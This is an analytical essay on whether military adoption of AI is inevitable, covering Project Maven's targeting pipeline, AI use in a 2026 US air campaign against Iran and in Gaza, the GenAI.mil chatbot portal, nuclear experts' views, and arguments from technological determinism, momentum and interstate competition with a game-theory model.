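# Is Military Use of Advanced AI Inevitable? What Drives, Slows and Limits Its Adoption

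## What military integration of AI means and how far it has gone

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, sort information, recommend actions or steer machines. Developers train most current systems on data instead of writing out rules. Computerised decision aids date from the 1970s, but the current phase began in 2017, when the United States set up a project to apply machine learning to drone footage. That project led to targeting software, and in late 2024 large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were added to it. American forces used both in a 38-day air campaign against Iran in the spring of 2026.

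Many officials and analysts now believe that armed forces, including nuclear forces, will inevitably build AI into everything they do. The claim is hard to test as stated because "AI" and "integration" can each mean many things. "AI" covers a program that counts trucks in a satellite photograph, a chatbot that fills in travel forms, and a drone that picks its own target.

### The kinds of system

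*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military systems by function: decision support, operation inside weapons, logistics and mission support, and administration. It argues that a criticism that is valid for one type often doesn't apply to another. For example, evidence that a face-matching tool misidentifies people has no bearing on software that schedules truck repairs.

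Developers train computer vision models on labelled images to detect vehicles, launchers or people in new footage. Each model does one narrow task. A language model learns from a far broader range of text and code, so the same model can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft a plan. A system that uses either kind of model to inform a person who makes the decision is called a decision-support system.

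Onboard autonomy is software inside a drone or missile that navigates or tracks a target without a signal from an operator. The extreme case is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Few drones are close to that level of autonomy. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, found that most drones in Ukraine still depend on their pilots' skill. Finally, office software means commercial chatbots used for memos, contracts and budgets.

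### From experiment to reliance

Integration means building AI into the routine work of an armed force so that the work relies on it. Earlier stages can range from a unit trying a tool in an exercise to a headquarters buying licences or staff using the program in their daily work. Reliance begins once the force has retired the old method and moved or retrained the people who knew it, so that the job would go badly if the software failed. Official announcements mostly report purchases and user numbers, which are evidence of use short of reliance.

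Integration can also go backwards. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, which the United States began in 2017. Manson said the project's first algorithms failed when they were used in Somalia. The software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They returned to it only after the project sent someone to sit with them and tune it, and after it had detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

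Integration can also be measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of functions in which a force uses AI, and depth is how much the work in any one function depends on it. An army that put a chatbot on every desk would have broad but shallow integration if its staff could work just as well without them. Integration would be deep but narrow if one targeting cell could not keep its present pace without AI software while the supply depots still ran on spreadsheets. People who predict that militaries will use AI in everything are usually predicting breadth, but most of the consequences they have in mind would come from depth.

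### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The deepest publicly documented military use of AI is the Maven Smart System, the main product of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Google was an early partner and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the interface that officers now use. The fullest public account of how the system works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

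The process starts with data from satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. A human analyst confirms or rejects each label. Confirmed targets appear on a shared map alongside friendly forces and civilian populations. An officer selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

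Language models let staff question this system in ordinary English and have it look for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also ask for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to the same article.

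Much of the gain comes from making data quicker to assemble. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. According to CSIS, a cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the output of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war, although exercises and wars are not directly comparable.

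A force that has shrunk a cell to 20 people cannot easily go back, which also suggests that AI is deeply integrated. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle at which a person acted. Computers were taking over three of them and turning the human into a supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Replacing one AI model with another is also hard. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over limits on how it could use the model, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that other models could not easily replace Claude on classified networks.

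### The figures from the war with Iran

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives the same total for the 38 days and sorts about 7,500 of the targets by type, but does not mention AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, linked AI to the strikes when he told a conference that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense reported the remark in *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* and added that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. Stanley's statement establishes that staff used Maven throughout the campaign, but not how many of the targets the software found or how many of those the staff would have found without it.

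Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised targeting capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The official was from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the government. The claim comes from Manson's book, and CSIS describes the official as anonymous. The best-known measure of what AI has done for American targeting therefore rests on one unnamed person, whose agency had been producing Maven's computer-vision models.

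Those are also rates of processing, and the campaign never sustained a rate close to the highest one. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. The average for the last two weeks was 273, according to a CSIS analysis reported in The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Something other than finding targets must have limited the pace, plausibly the supply of munitions. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported Stanley as saying that the war had exposed the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of the weapons stock.

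The low end of the range is doubtful as well. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the number of targets hit on the first day at roughly 1,000 and says this was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was only a little more than double, American forces were hitting several hundred targets a day in 2003 without Maven, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 100. The official probably meant targets that staff find and develop from scratch, whereas an opening wave draws on lists prepared beforehand. Either way, the tenfold gain does not show that striking power rose tenfold. Manson, who has followed the project closely, said of the 1,000 strikes on the first day that this "doesn't have to be because of AI".

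A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven on classified networks rose 89 per cent month on month during the war, and that daily consumption at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. By the outlet's measure of a heavy civilian user, that is as much as about 80,000 such users would consume. These figures are good evidence of routine use, but they don't measure the quality of the decisions.

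Some figures come from interested parties. In June 2026 the Justice Department filed sworn testimony from Stanley about military use of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It did so to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. eWeek reported the testimony under the headline *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

Nobody has published an error rate. On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare's account of a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, and it was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely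 to have caused the error. Klare considers AI's role unclear, and the public evidence does not settle it. A fast system will pass on outdated map data as readily as correct data, so the speed figures are worth little without some measure of how thoroughly people checked the targets.

The totals also don't measure what the strikes achieved. Steckler compares them to the sortie and bomb counts of the Vietnam War, which were notoriously poor measures of success, and judges that faster targeting over Iran has neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights.

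### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI to generate targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its forces in Gaza have used Habsora (the Gospel), which proposes buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected fighters. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, writes that such tools increased the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Tech Brew traces these numbers to a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, who was describing what one system could generate. The American figure of 5,000 also describes capacity and also comes from someone from the institution that owns the software.

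How well the two systems perform is unknown and disputed. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, doubts that outsiders can settle the question, because the records are secret and even the army often cannot establish who was killed on a battlefield. He adds that the law of war requires militaries to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike. A tool that finds many more lawful targets therefore raises the total number of civilian deaths the law permits, even if every target is lawful and no strike breaks the rule.

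### An office chatbot for three million people

Far more American personnel use AI through GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The announcement was abrupt, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified material (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is intended for work on planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents.

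Use of generative AI in the department has grown very fast. About 80,000 people used it before the GenAI.mil portal opened. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried the portal and that about half a million used such tools nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. These totals are uncertain. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly figure from another senior official. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so one official was mistaken or the two were counting different things. Estimates of the workforce also differ. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, uses 3.5 million, which would put Mazol's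 1.7 million at just under half.

The most useful figure is the half million daily users, because it comes closest to measuring routine use. There is little evidence of how much users rely on AI. Michael said that a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Another official said his team rated its own AI-written report the best it had produced in five years. Rogelberg found no outside check on quality.

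### Heavy use in some places, little in others

By late 2026 Maven was also spreading across the US military. Every combatant command, a joint headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport, uses it. In September, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported more than 100,000 users, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Pentagon has made Maven a permanent budget item, requested $2.3 billion for it and a companion system in the 2027 financial year, and begun to extend it to force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. The military's reliance on Maven grows as it replaces the alternatives, and Stanley told a September audience that included Defense One's reporter that it had already replaced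 "six, eight, ten" older systems.

But 100,000 users are only about three per cent of the department, and they are concentrated in intelligence and operations. Steckler describes American military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data, and reports that the best object-detection models lose roughly 30 per cent of their performance on hardware small enough for a drone. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has made no public statement about them since. They expect adoption to stay within a handful of offices that adopted AI early unless the department trains people and develops ways to test what it buys.

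Stanley told that September audience that "AI in everything" would happen naturally, whatever the Pentagon did. But later that month he told another conference that AI was going into everything and that this scared him, because neither the department nor industry had the computing capacity to run it.

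## What it would mean for military AI to be inevitable

When Stanley told his audience that "AI in everything" would happen whatever the Pentagon did, he may have meant that the technology follows its own course, that the Pentagon has built too much around AI to turn back, that its rivals leave it no choice, or just that the outcome was very likely. Someone can believe one of these claims without believing the others, and different evidence would count against each.

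### Technology with a logic of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies can only adapt to it. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991) argued against it in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describing it as the common belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a weaker version, in which society and technology influence each other but technology has more influence. If the strong version were true, then once software could recognise a truck in an aerial photograph, every army would end up with something like Maven, whatever its government wanted.

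Societies that had the same technical knowledge but used it in lastingly different ways would refute that claim, and historians have found such societies. *Technological inevitability* (2008), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, describes Hughes's study of the electrification of Western societies between 1880 and 1930. The same scientific discoveries led to fundamentally different power systems because national politics and institutions differed. According to *Momentum*, a paper on concepts in technology studies, few researchers still hold the deterministic view.

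Part of the case for inevitability holds up as a point about when technologies arrive. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power. Similarly, the basic methods for training neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and then somebody was bound to try them. This is a good reason to think the methods would be invented, but a much weaker basis for predicting what armies would do with them.

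The military historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, makes that gap his main subject. He accepts that technology changes warfare more than anything else does. If Alexander the Great came back to command the coalition in Afghanistan in 2008, he would understand surprise and terrain, but a sergeant on his staff would handle the aircraft and drones better. Roland denies, though, that technology dictates how people fight, calling it "a possibility, not an imperative". He borrows an image from the medievalist Lynn White, who argued that the stirrup opened a door for the armoured knight and that people then had to decide whether to go through it. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States, separated from continental Europe by water, developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers, whose enemies were close by, concentrated on fighters.

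Roland (2020) concludes in *Is military technology deterministic?* that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. In an earlier essay, he explains that this is because nobody can predict human activity with certainty. This rules out inevitability in the strict sense, but most officials who use the word do not need that sense, since a planner who thought an outcome 99 per cent likely would treat it as settled.

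### Systems that become hard to stop

Hughes rejected both determinism and the view that societies can shape technology however and whenever they like. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of an essay collection with the same title, describes his idea of technological momentum as a position between the two. A technical system gains momentum, becoming harder to change, as money, skills and institutions gather around it. Dafoe attributes this to sunk costs and gives the example of American cities, which spread out to suit cars and are now hard to remake for pedestrians.

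Roland allows for something similar, with the American military and its contractors in mind. People who want a new technology may hire others to develop it, and the arrangement can become self-sustaining. It may eventually lead to outcomes they would not have chosen and that do not serve their interests.

If military AI is inevitable because of momentum, earlier decisions made it so. Maven has some momentum by now, since it has a permanent budget line and has replaced older systems, but an AI system that nobody has built has none. The argument from momentum would be wrong if armed forces regularly dropped large, established systems without much trouble.

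States have sometimes dropped very large military systems. At the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, by the estimate Roland gives, the Egyptians and Hittites fielded 5,000 chariots between them, supported by supply and maintenance trains. Within a century the chariot was no longer the region's dominant weapon. Historians disagree about why. Iron weapons may have let infantry stand up to chariots, or the cost of horses may have bankrupted the states that kept them. Whatever the cause, momentum did not keep the chariot dominant. Dafoe also thinks people overstate how far early choices tie a society to one technology, because the path that won usually had better costs and benefits anyway.

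### Rivals who leave no choice

In his own theory, published in 2015, Dafoe tries to use selection to explain why long-run trends look determined when historians who study particular decisions see people choosing freely. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military strength. Its neighbours must then either adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Dafoe responds to the image of the open door by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

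The pressure can work without a war, because governments imagine a war they might lose and change course beforehand. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. He concedes that such anticipation makes the theory harder to test, because a government acting on an imagined threat looks much like one acting on ideology.

His best example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was lost. For roughly 200 years, nobody took advantage of that choice. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return in a year with more. A revolution followed within 15 years, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan could refuse guns for as long as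 it did partly because it is an island.

Selection does not guarantee that a threatened state will adopt a technology. Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* examines why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising while Qing China failed. Dafoe can answer that China suffered for its failure, which fits "adopt or lose". But if both adopters and non-adopters count as confirmation, the theory needs some other test that it could fail. The most damaging evidence would be a state that faced capable rivals, rejected a technology that gave those rivals an advantage, and lost nothing by it over a long period. Researchers would also have to measure the advantage separately, because inferring it from universal adoption would make the argument circular.

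Roland's example of chariots supports Dafoe here, although Roland used it to argue against determinism. When chariots reached the Near East, he writes, states either adopted them or "ceased to compete in interstate war". For several centuries, states had about as little choice as Japan had in 1853. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but he thinks it still matters because the fear of falling behind an adversary can influence even governments that expect no invasion.

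### A very likely outcome

"Inevitable" is often just an emphatic way of saying "very likely". This is the most modest meaning and the easiest to defend, provided the speaker gives a date and says what would count as the event. One miss does not refute a forecast made with 90 per cent confidence, though a long run of misses by the same forecaster would. Stanley gave no date and did not say what would count, so no event could prove him wrong.

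### From one use to every use

It is also unclear what is supposed to be inevitable. People who make the claim switch between four versions of it, some far stronger than others.

| Claim | What would prove it wrong | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some armed force will use AI for something | No force ever does | Already true |
| Every major power will use AI in combat | A major power that fights a war without it | Open: American forces have used it, but China has not fought a major war since 1979 |
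| A particular use will happen, such as AI in nuclear warning | Nothing, unless the claim has a date | Differs from one use to the next |
| Every force will rely on AI for every function | One function in one force that does not rely on it | False at present |

One example is enough to establish the top row, and there are several. American forces used Maven over Iran, Israel used AI to generate targets in Gaza, and *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) describes Maven's part in supporting Ukraine's operations against Russia. The bottom row, ubiquity, is a claim about every function in every force, so such examples cannot establish it and a single exception would disprove it.

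Suppose that an armed force has 50 functions and that each has a 95 per cent chance of coming to rely on AI by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 50 will do so is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If each chance is 99 per cent, the probability is about 60 per cent. The chances are not independent, because the same cheap software or frightening rival would lead the force to adopt AI in many functions at once, and this raises the probability. But someone can be nearly sure about each function separately and still have good reason to doubt that all of them will come to rely on AI.

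The claims in the middle each need their own evidence. A power that uses AI to sort drone footage has used it in combat, but that is little evidence of whether it will field a weapon that picks its own targets. A power can also use AI in combat without relying on it much.

### What the nuclear experts called inevitable

In August 2025 Wired reported that nuclear experts considered the mixing of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable. The reporter had interviewed about a dozen of them that July at the University of Chicago, where they had come to teach Nobel laureates about nuclear war. According to *Which Way to Armageddon?*, his follow-up post for Angry Planet, they also told him that the mixing was probably already happening. Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, regarded it as a fait accompli but, like many of the others, was less sure exactly what it meant.

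If AI and nuclear weapons were probably already mixing, then what the experts called inevitable must include fairly modest uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) mentions planning and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part will fail) as areas where AI could help, and argues that people should keep the critical decisions. One AI maintenance program at one missile base would make "AI and nuclear weapons will mix" true. On this reading, the experts were applying the weakest claim in the table to nuclear forces.

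One of them, the retired US Air Force major general Bob Latiff, went much further and came close to predicting ubiquity. He said that AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything", in remarks repeated by PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that adoption could be slow, since Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe found in *Engines of power* that electricity took many decades to spread across military branches. Unlike the electricity that powers launch equipment, AI might well advise people on whether to launch, which worried Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists. He feared that someone would insist on automating parts of the system, which would then produce recommendations "that people aren't equipped to understand".

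Neither account reports any of the experts predicting that a machine will be allowed to order a nuclear strike. According to PC Gamer, they seemed to agree that people should keep making that decision, which is a view about what ought to happen. The laureates ended the week by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force. This appeal makes sense only if the laureates thought governments still had a choice.

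The interviews are weak evidence. A dozen specialists gave their opinions about secret systems, and Wolfsthal complained that "nobody really knows what AI is". The interviews are good grounds for expecting some use of AI in nuclear forces, but a more specific prediction would require knowing which use each expert had in mind.

### Sixteen years of Pentagon research calls

Officials also present military AI as inevitable in the documents used to decide what gets funded. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) studied the Pentagon's grant solicitations, which invite academics to propose research. The study began with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's public grants database, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. The Department of Defense issued 9,292 of these, from which the researchers kept the 7,187 documents that were PDFs.

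They then built a searchable database, grouped solicitations with nearly identical titles to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical model to sort passages by topic. These tools helped them choose what to read closely. They focused on three programmes that the Pentagon classes as basic research, and separately on 101 search results from DARPA, its agency for advanced research.

In the basic-research calls they found a recurring pattern, which they named the "one small problem" caveat. The writer praises a method, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap. From about 2020 the calls combined this caveat with statements that AI was coming regardless. One call from that year said that machine learning improves effectiveness and cited the success of driverless cars, which then ran only in limited trials. It also noted that tiny changes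 in conditions could easily defeat deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. A 2021 call predicted, without citing evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but acknowledged that the real world commonly violates key technical assumptions.

Widder and colleagues, who openly criticize military funding for AI research, present their reading as indicative and do not count how many calls contain such statements. The combination they describe is understandable, since a call for research has to identify an unsolved problem to justify funding. A technology can also be flawed and still be on its way, as cars were when early models broke down constantly.

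In 2017 and 2018, solicitations cited deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. Within about three years, the same department was treating its spread as inevitable in its solicitations. Deep learning had improved in the meantime, but the solicitations still listed fundamental weaknesses, and Widder and colleagues found no clear public military successes that would explain the new confidence.

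### When a belief helps to bring itself about

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that makes itself come true. In the standard example, which Jedlička retells, customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Believing that military AI is inevitable can help make it so. A general who is sure that AI will take over image analysis has little reason to train more human analysts or maintain the older software, and after some years the force may be unable to do the work without AI. A rival that sees these purchases may buy AI too, which the first force then takes as proof that it was right. Researchers may also move to the areas that receive funding. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by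 Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

Csernatoni and colleagues go further and argue that mythmaking by governments and technology companies sustains the belief that AI's use in war is inevitable. One of them, Marijn Hoijtink, adds that failed experiments do little to weaken this belief, because a military can always call them lessons learned or point to the next experiment. The "one small problem" caveat works in much the same way. These accounts of how the belief survives are plausible, but they do not measure how much adoption it causes. Widder and colleagues, for instance, studied what the Pentagon asked for but did not trace which grants it awarded or which weapons resulted.

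A prediction can also reinforce itself and be correct. When customers run on a bank that is already insolvent, their panic hastens a failure that would have happened anyway. Two of the statements that Widder and colleagues criticised look much better now than when officials wrote them. The officials gave poor reasons, but they were broadly right about where the technology was heading. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network unaided, although the network had no active defenders and the models were given some extra starting access.

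Dafoe makes a related reply to critics who say that talk of inevitability robs citizens of their power to choose. He argues that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where change will be difficult, or they will waste their effort. He has an interest in the matter, since his employer makes Gemini, which the Pentagon uses, but his argument holds regardless. If AI targeting would give a rival a real advantage, a military that stopped believing in that advantage would only delay having to face it, as Japan did.

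Where AI brings no such advantage, armed forces may keep buying it mostly because they believe in it. Their belief cannot make the technology win wars. Roland lists strategic bombing and the American "revolution in military affairs" among the innovations that were supposed to bring inevitable triumph, but armed forces adopted both without achieving it.

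## The argument that competition forces states to adopt AI

Dafoe's theory is about trends that run for centuries. People who call military AI inevitable usually have the next decade or two in mind, and a particular rival. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, mentions "the inevitable integration of AI into the military domain" in passing and moves straight on to safeguards. It never argues for the inevitability, but it opens with Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The argument behind such remarks has four premises and a conclusion:

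1. AI gives a large military advantage.
2. Rivals will take that advantage.
3. A state that holds back will lose wars or have to give in to threats.
4. No state can verify that its rivals are holding back.
5. Therefore every major power must adopt AI.

### The four premises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the strongest recent case for the first premise. AI can already sort data from land, sea, air and computer networks faster than officers can, and they expect AI hackers to be faster and cheaper than human ones. Later systems might destroy a country's critical infrastructure in one cyberattack, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that its nuclear deterrent depends on.

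There is fairly good evidence for the near-term advantages, including the 20-person targeting cell in the American exercises and the British test in which OpenAI's models took over a simulated company network. But faster targeting did not bring strategic success over Iran, and nobody has built the more dramatic weapons. Governments have also misjudged who would gain from a new technology. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of European leaders before 1914, who thought railways and fast-firing artillery would favour the attacker, when in fact they favoured the defender and led to four years of trench warfare.

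A defender of the argument can reply that a government doesn't need to be sure it would fall behind without AI, because even a modest chance of a crippling disadvantage is worth guarding against. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, observes that armed forces want to avoid fielding inferior equipment and so will generally pursue any technology that might help them fight. That risk is a good reason to pay for research, trials and trained staff, but a force can have all of those without relying on AI for anything.

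Plenty of evidence shows that rivals want military AI. According to AI Frontiers, China's armed forces have spent a decade on an "intelligentization" programme that covers decision aids, drone swarms and the merging of data from different units. Iran used AI in 2026 to track tankers and American helicopters. The Belfer Center notes that smaller states can now license commercial models instead of building their own, and cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023.

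That is still a small sum for an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, applies a standard definition that separates arms races from states' ordinary efforts to improve their forces, and finds that spending on AI is too low to qualify. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He is right that this is not an arms race, but competition could still push states to adopt AI. Software costs little compared with ships, and private companies pay for most of the development, so AI could spread through an armed force without taking up much of its budget.

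A bigger difficulty is that rivals don't want AI for everything. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The requests were public, so secret projects may exist, but the claim that rivals will adopt AI still needs to be checked for each use.

The third premise is that states lose if they fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fact that no higher authority protects states, so each must maintain its own strength relative to others. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Perry's visit to Japan is a milder example of such an imbalance.

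But many states have fallen behind without losing their power to resist. AI Frontiers notes that Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany 17, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916 and remained a threat until the war ended. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700. A state that can retaliate after any attack has less to fear from falling behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear forces.

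AI might be different if the leader's systems could improve themselves so quickly that nobody ever caught up. AI Frontiers treats this as conceivable but unproven, and adds that the fear of it already influences governments. If such a lead is possible, it is a reason to worry about who builds the most capable models, but it has little to do with whether an army uses AI in its supply depots. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state could also respond to a runaway rival by sabotaging its AI projects. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter attempts at dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. If they are right, a state that is behind has an alternative to copying the leader.

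The fourth premise is the most plausible as it stands. Analysts can count a rival's ships and missiles, but they can do little to assess its AI beyond estimating the size of its data centres. Even a state that tests its own model learns little about how it will perform in battle. Some uses would be easier to check than others. However, a state that can't confirm its rival's restraint also can't confirm its progress, which makes the second premise harder to establish.

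### A two-state example

A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how the premises fit together. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to adopt AI for some military purpose. If neither adopts it, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both do, their advantages cancel out and each gets 2. Any state that adopts AI also loses c points for the misidentified targets, wasted weapons and accidents that unreliable systems cause.

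| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 − c |
| **A adopts** | A: 4 − c, B: 0 | A: 2 − c, B: 2 − c |

If B holds back, A gets 4 − c by adopting and 3 by holding back, so adopting is better when c is below 1. If B adopts, A gets 2 − c by adopting and 0 by holding back, so adopting is better when c is below 2. The same payoffs and thresholds apply to B.

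When c is below 1, adopting is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does. Both states adopt and each gets 2 − c, although each would have received 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think competition makes military AI inevitable usually have this situation in mind.

When c is between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. If c is 1.5 and both hold back, each gets 3 and would get only 2.5 by adopting. If both adopt, each gets 0.5 and would get 0 by stopping. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will adopt with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4 − c − 2p from adopting and 3 − 3p from holding back, so adopting is better when p is greater than c − 1. With c at 1.5, A should adopt if it thinks B is more likely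 than not to do so. With c at 1.1, A should adopt if it thinks the probability is above 10 per cent.

When c is above 2, a state does better by holding back whether or not its rival adopts the unreliable system. At c = 2.5, for example, a state that adopts gets 1.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and −0.5 instead of 0 if its rival adopts.

The model shows that all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them covers the harm unreliable AI can do to the state that uses it. Defining "advantage" in the first premise as the advantage that remains after accounting for failures would repair the argument. But the premise would then need much better evidence than targeting speeds, including error rates that nobody has published.

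The numbers are invented, as is the assumption that both states face the same ones, so they do not measure China or the United States. Real governments can also adopt a little at a time and respond to what they see. If the two states play the same game repeatedly, observe each other's moves, and each threatens to adopt for good once the other does, both can rationally hold back even when c is zero, provided they give each round at least half the weight of the one before. This requires each state to see what its rival has done, which it cannot do under the fourth premise.

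The model also assumes that both states are better off if neither adopts. That is reasonable for weapons that mainly threaten the other side, but not for software that predicts when a truck will break down, which an army would want even if it had no rivals. The harm an error can do varies just as much between uses. A mislabelled photograph does little harm if an analyst checks it, but a false warning of nuclear attack could start a nuclear war. Competition could therefore make some uses of AI nearly certain and still leave states with strong reasons to avoid others.

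### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the middle range of costs, a state's choice depends on what it believes about its rival. The United States badly misjudged its rival twice in the 1950s.

At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet Union flew the same ten long-range bombers past six times. Americans thought they had seen 60 aircraft and estimated Soviet production rates from that number, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012). The next year Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, held three months of hearings, which concluded that the Soviets already had more of the most advanced bombers than the United States and would gain air superiority by 1960 unless the US Air Force got more money.

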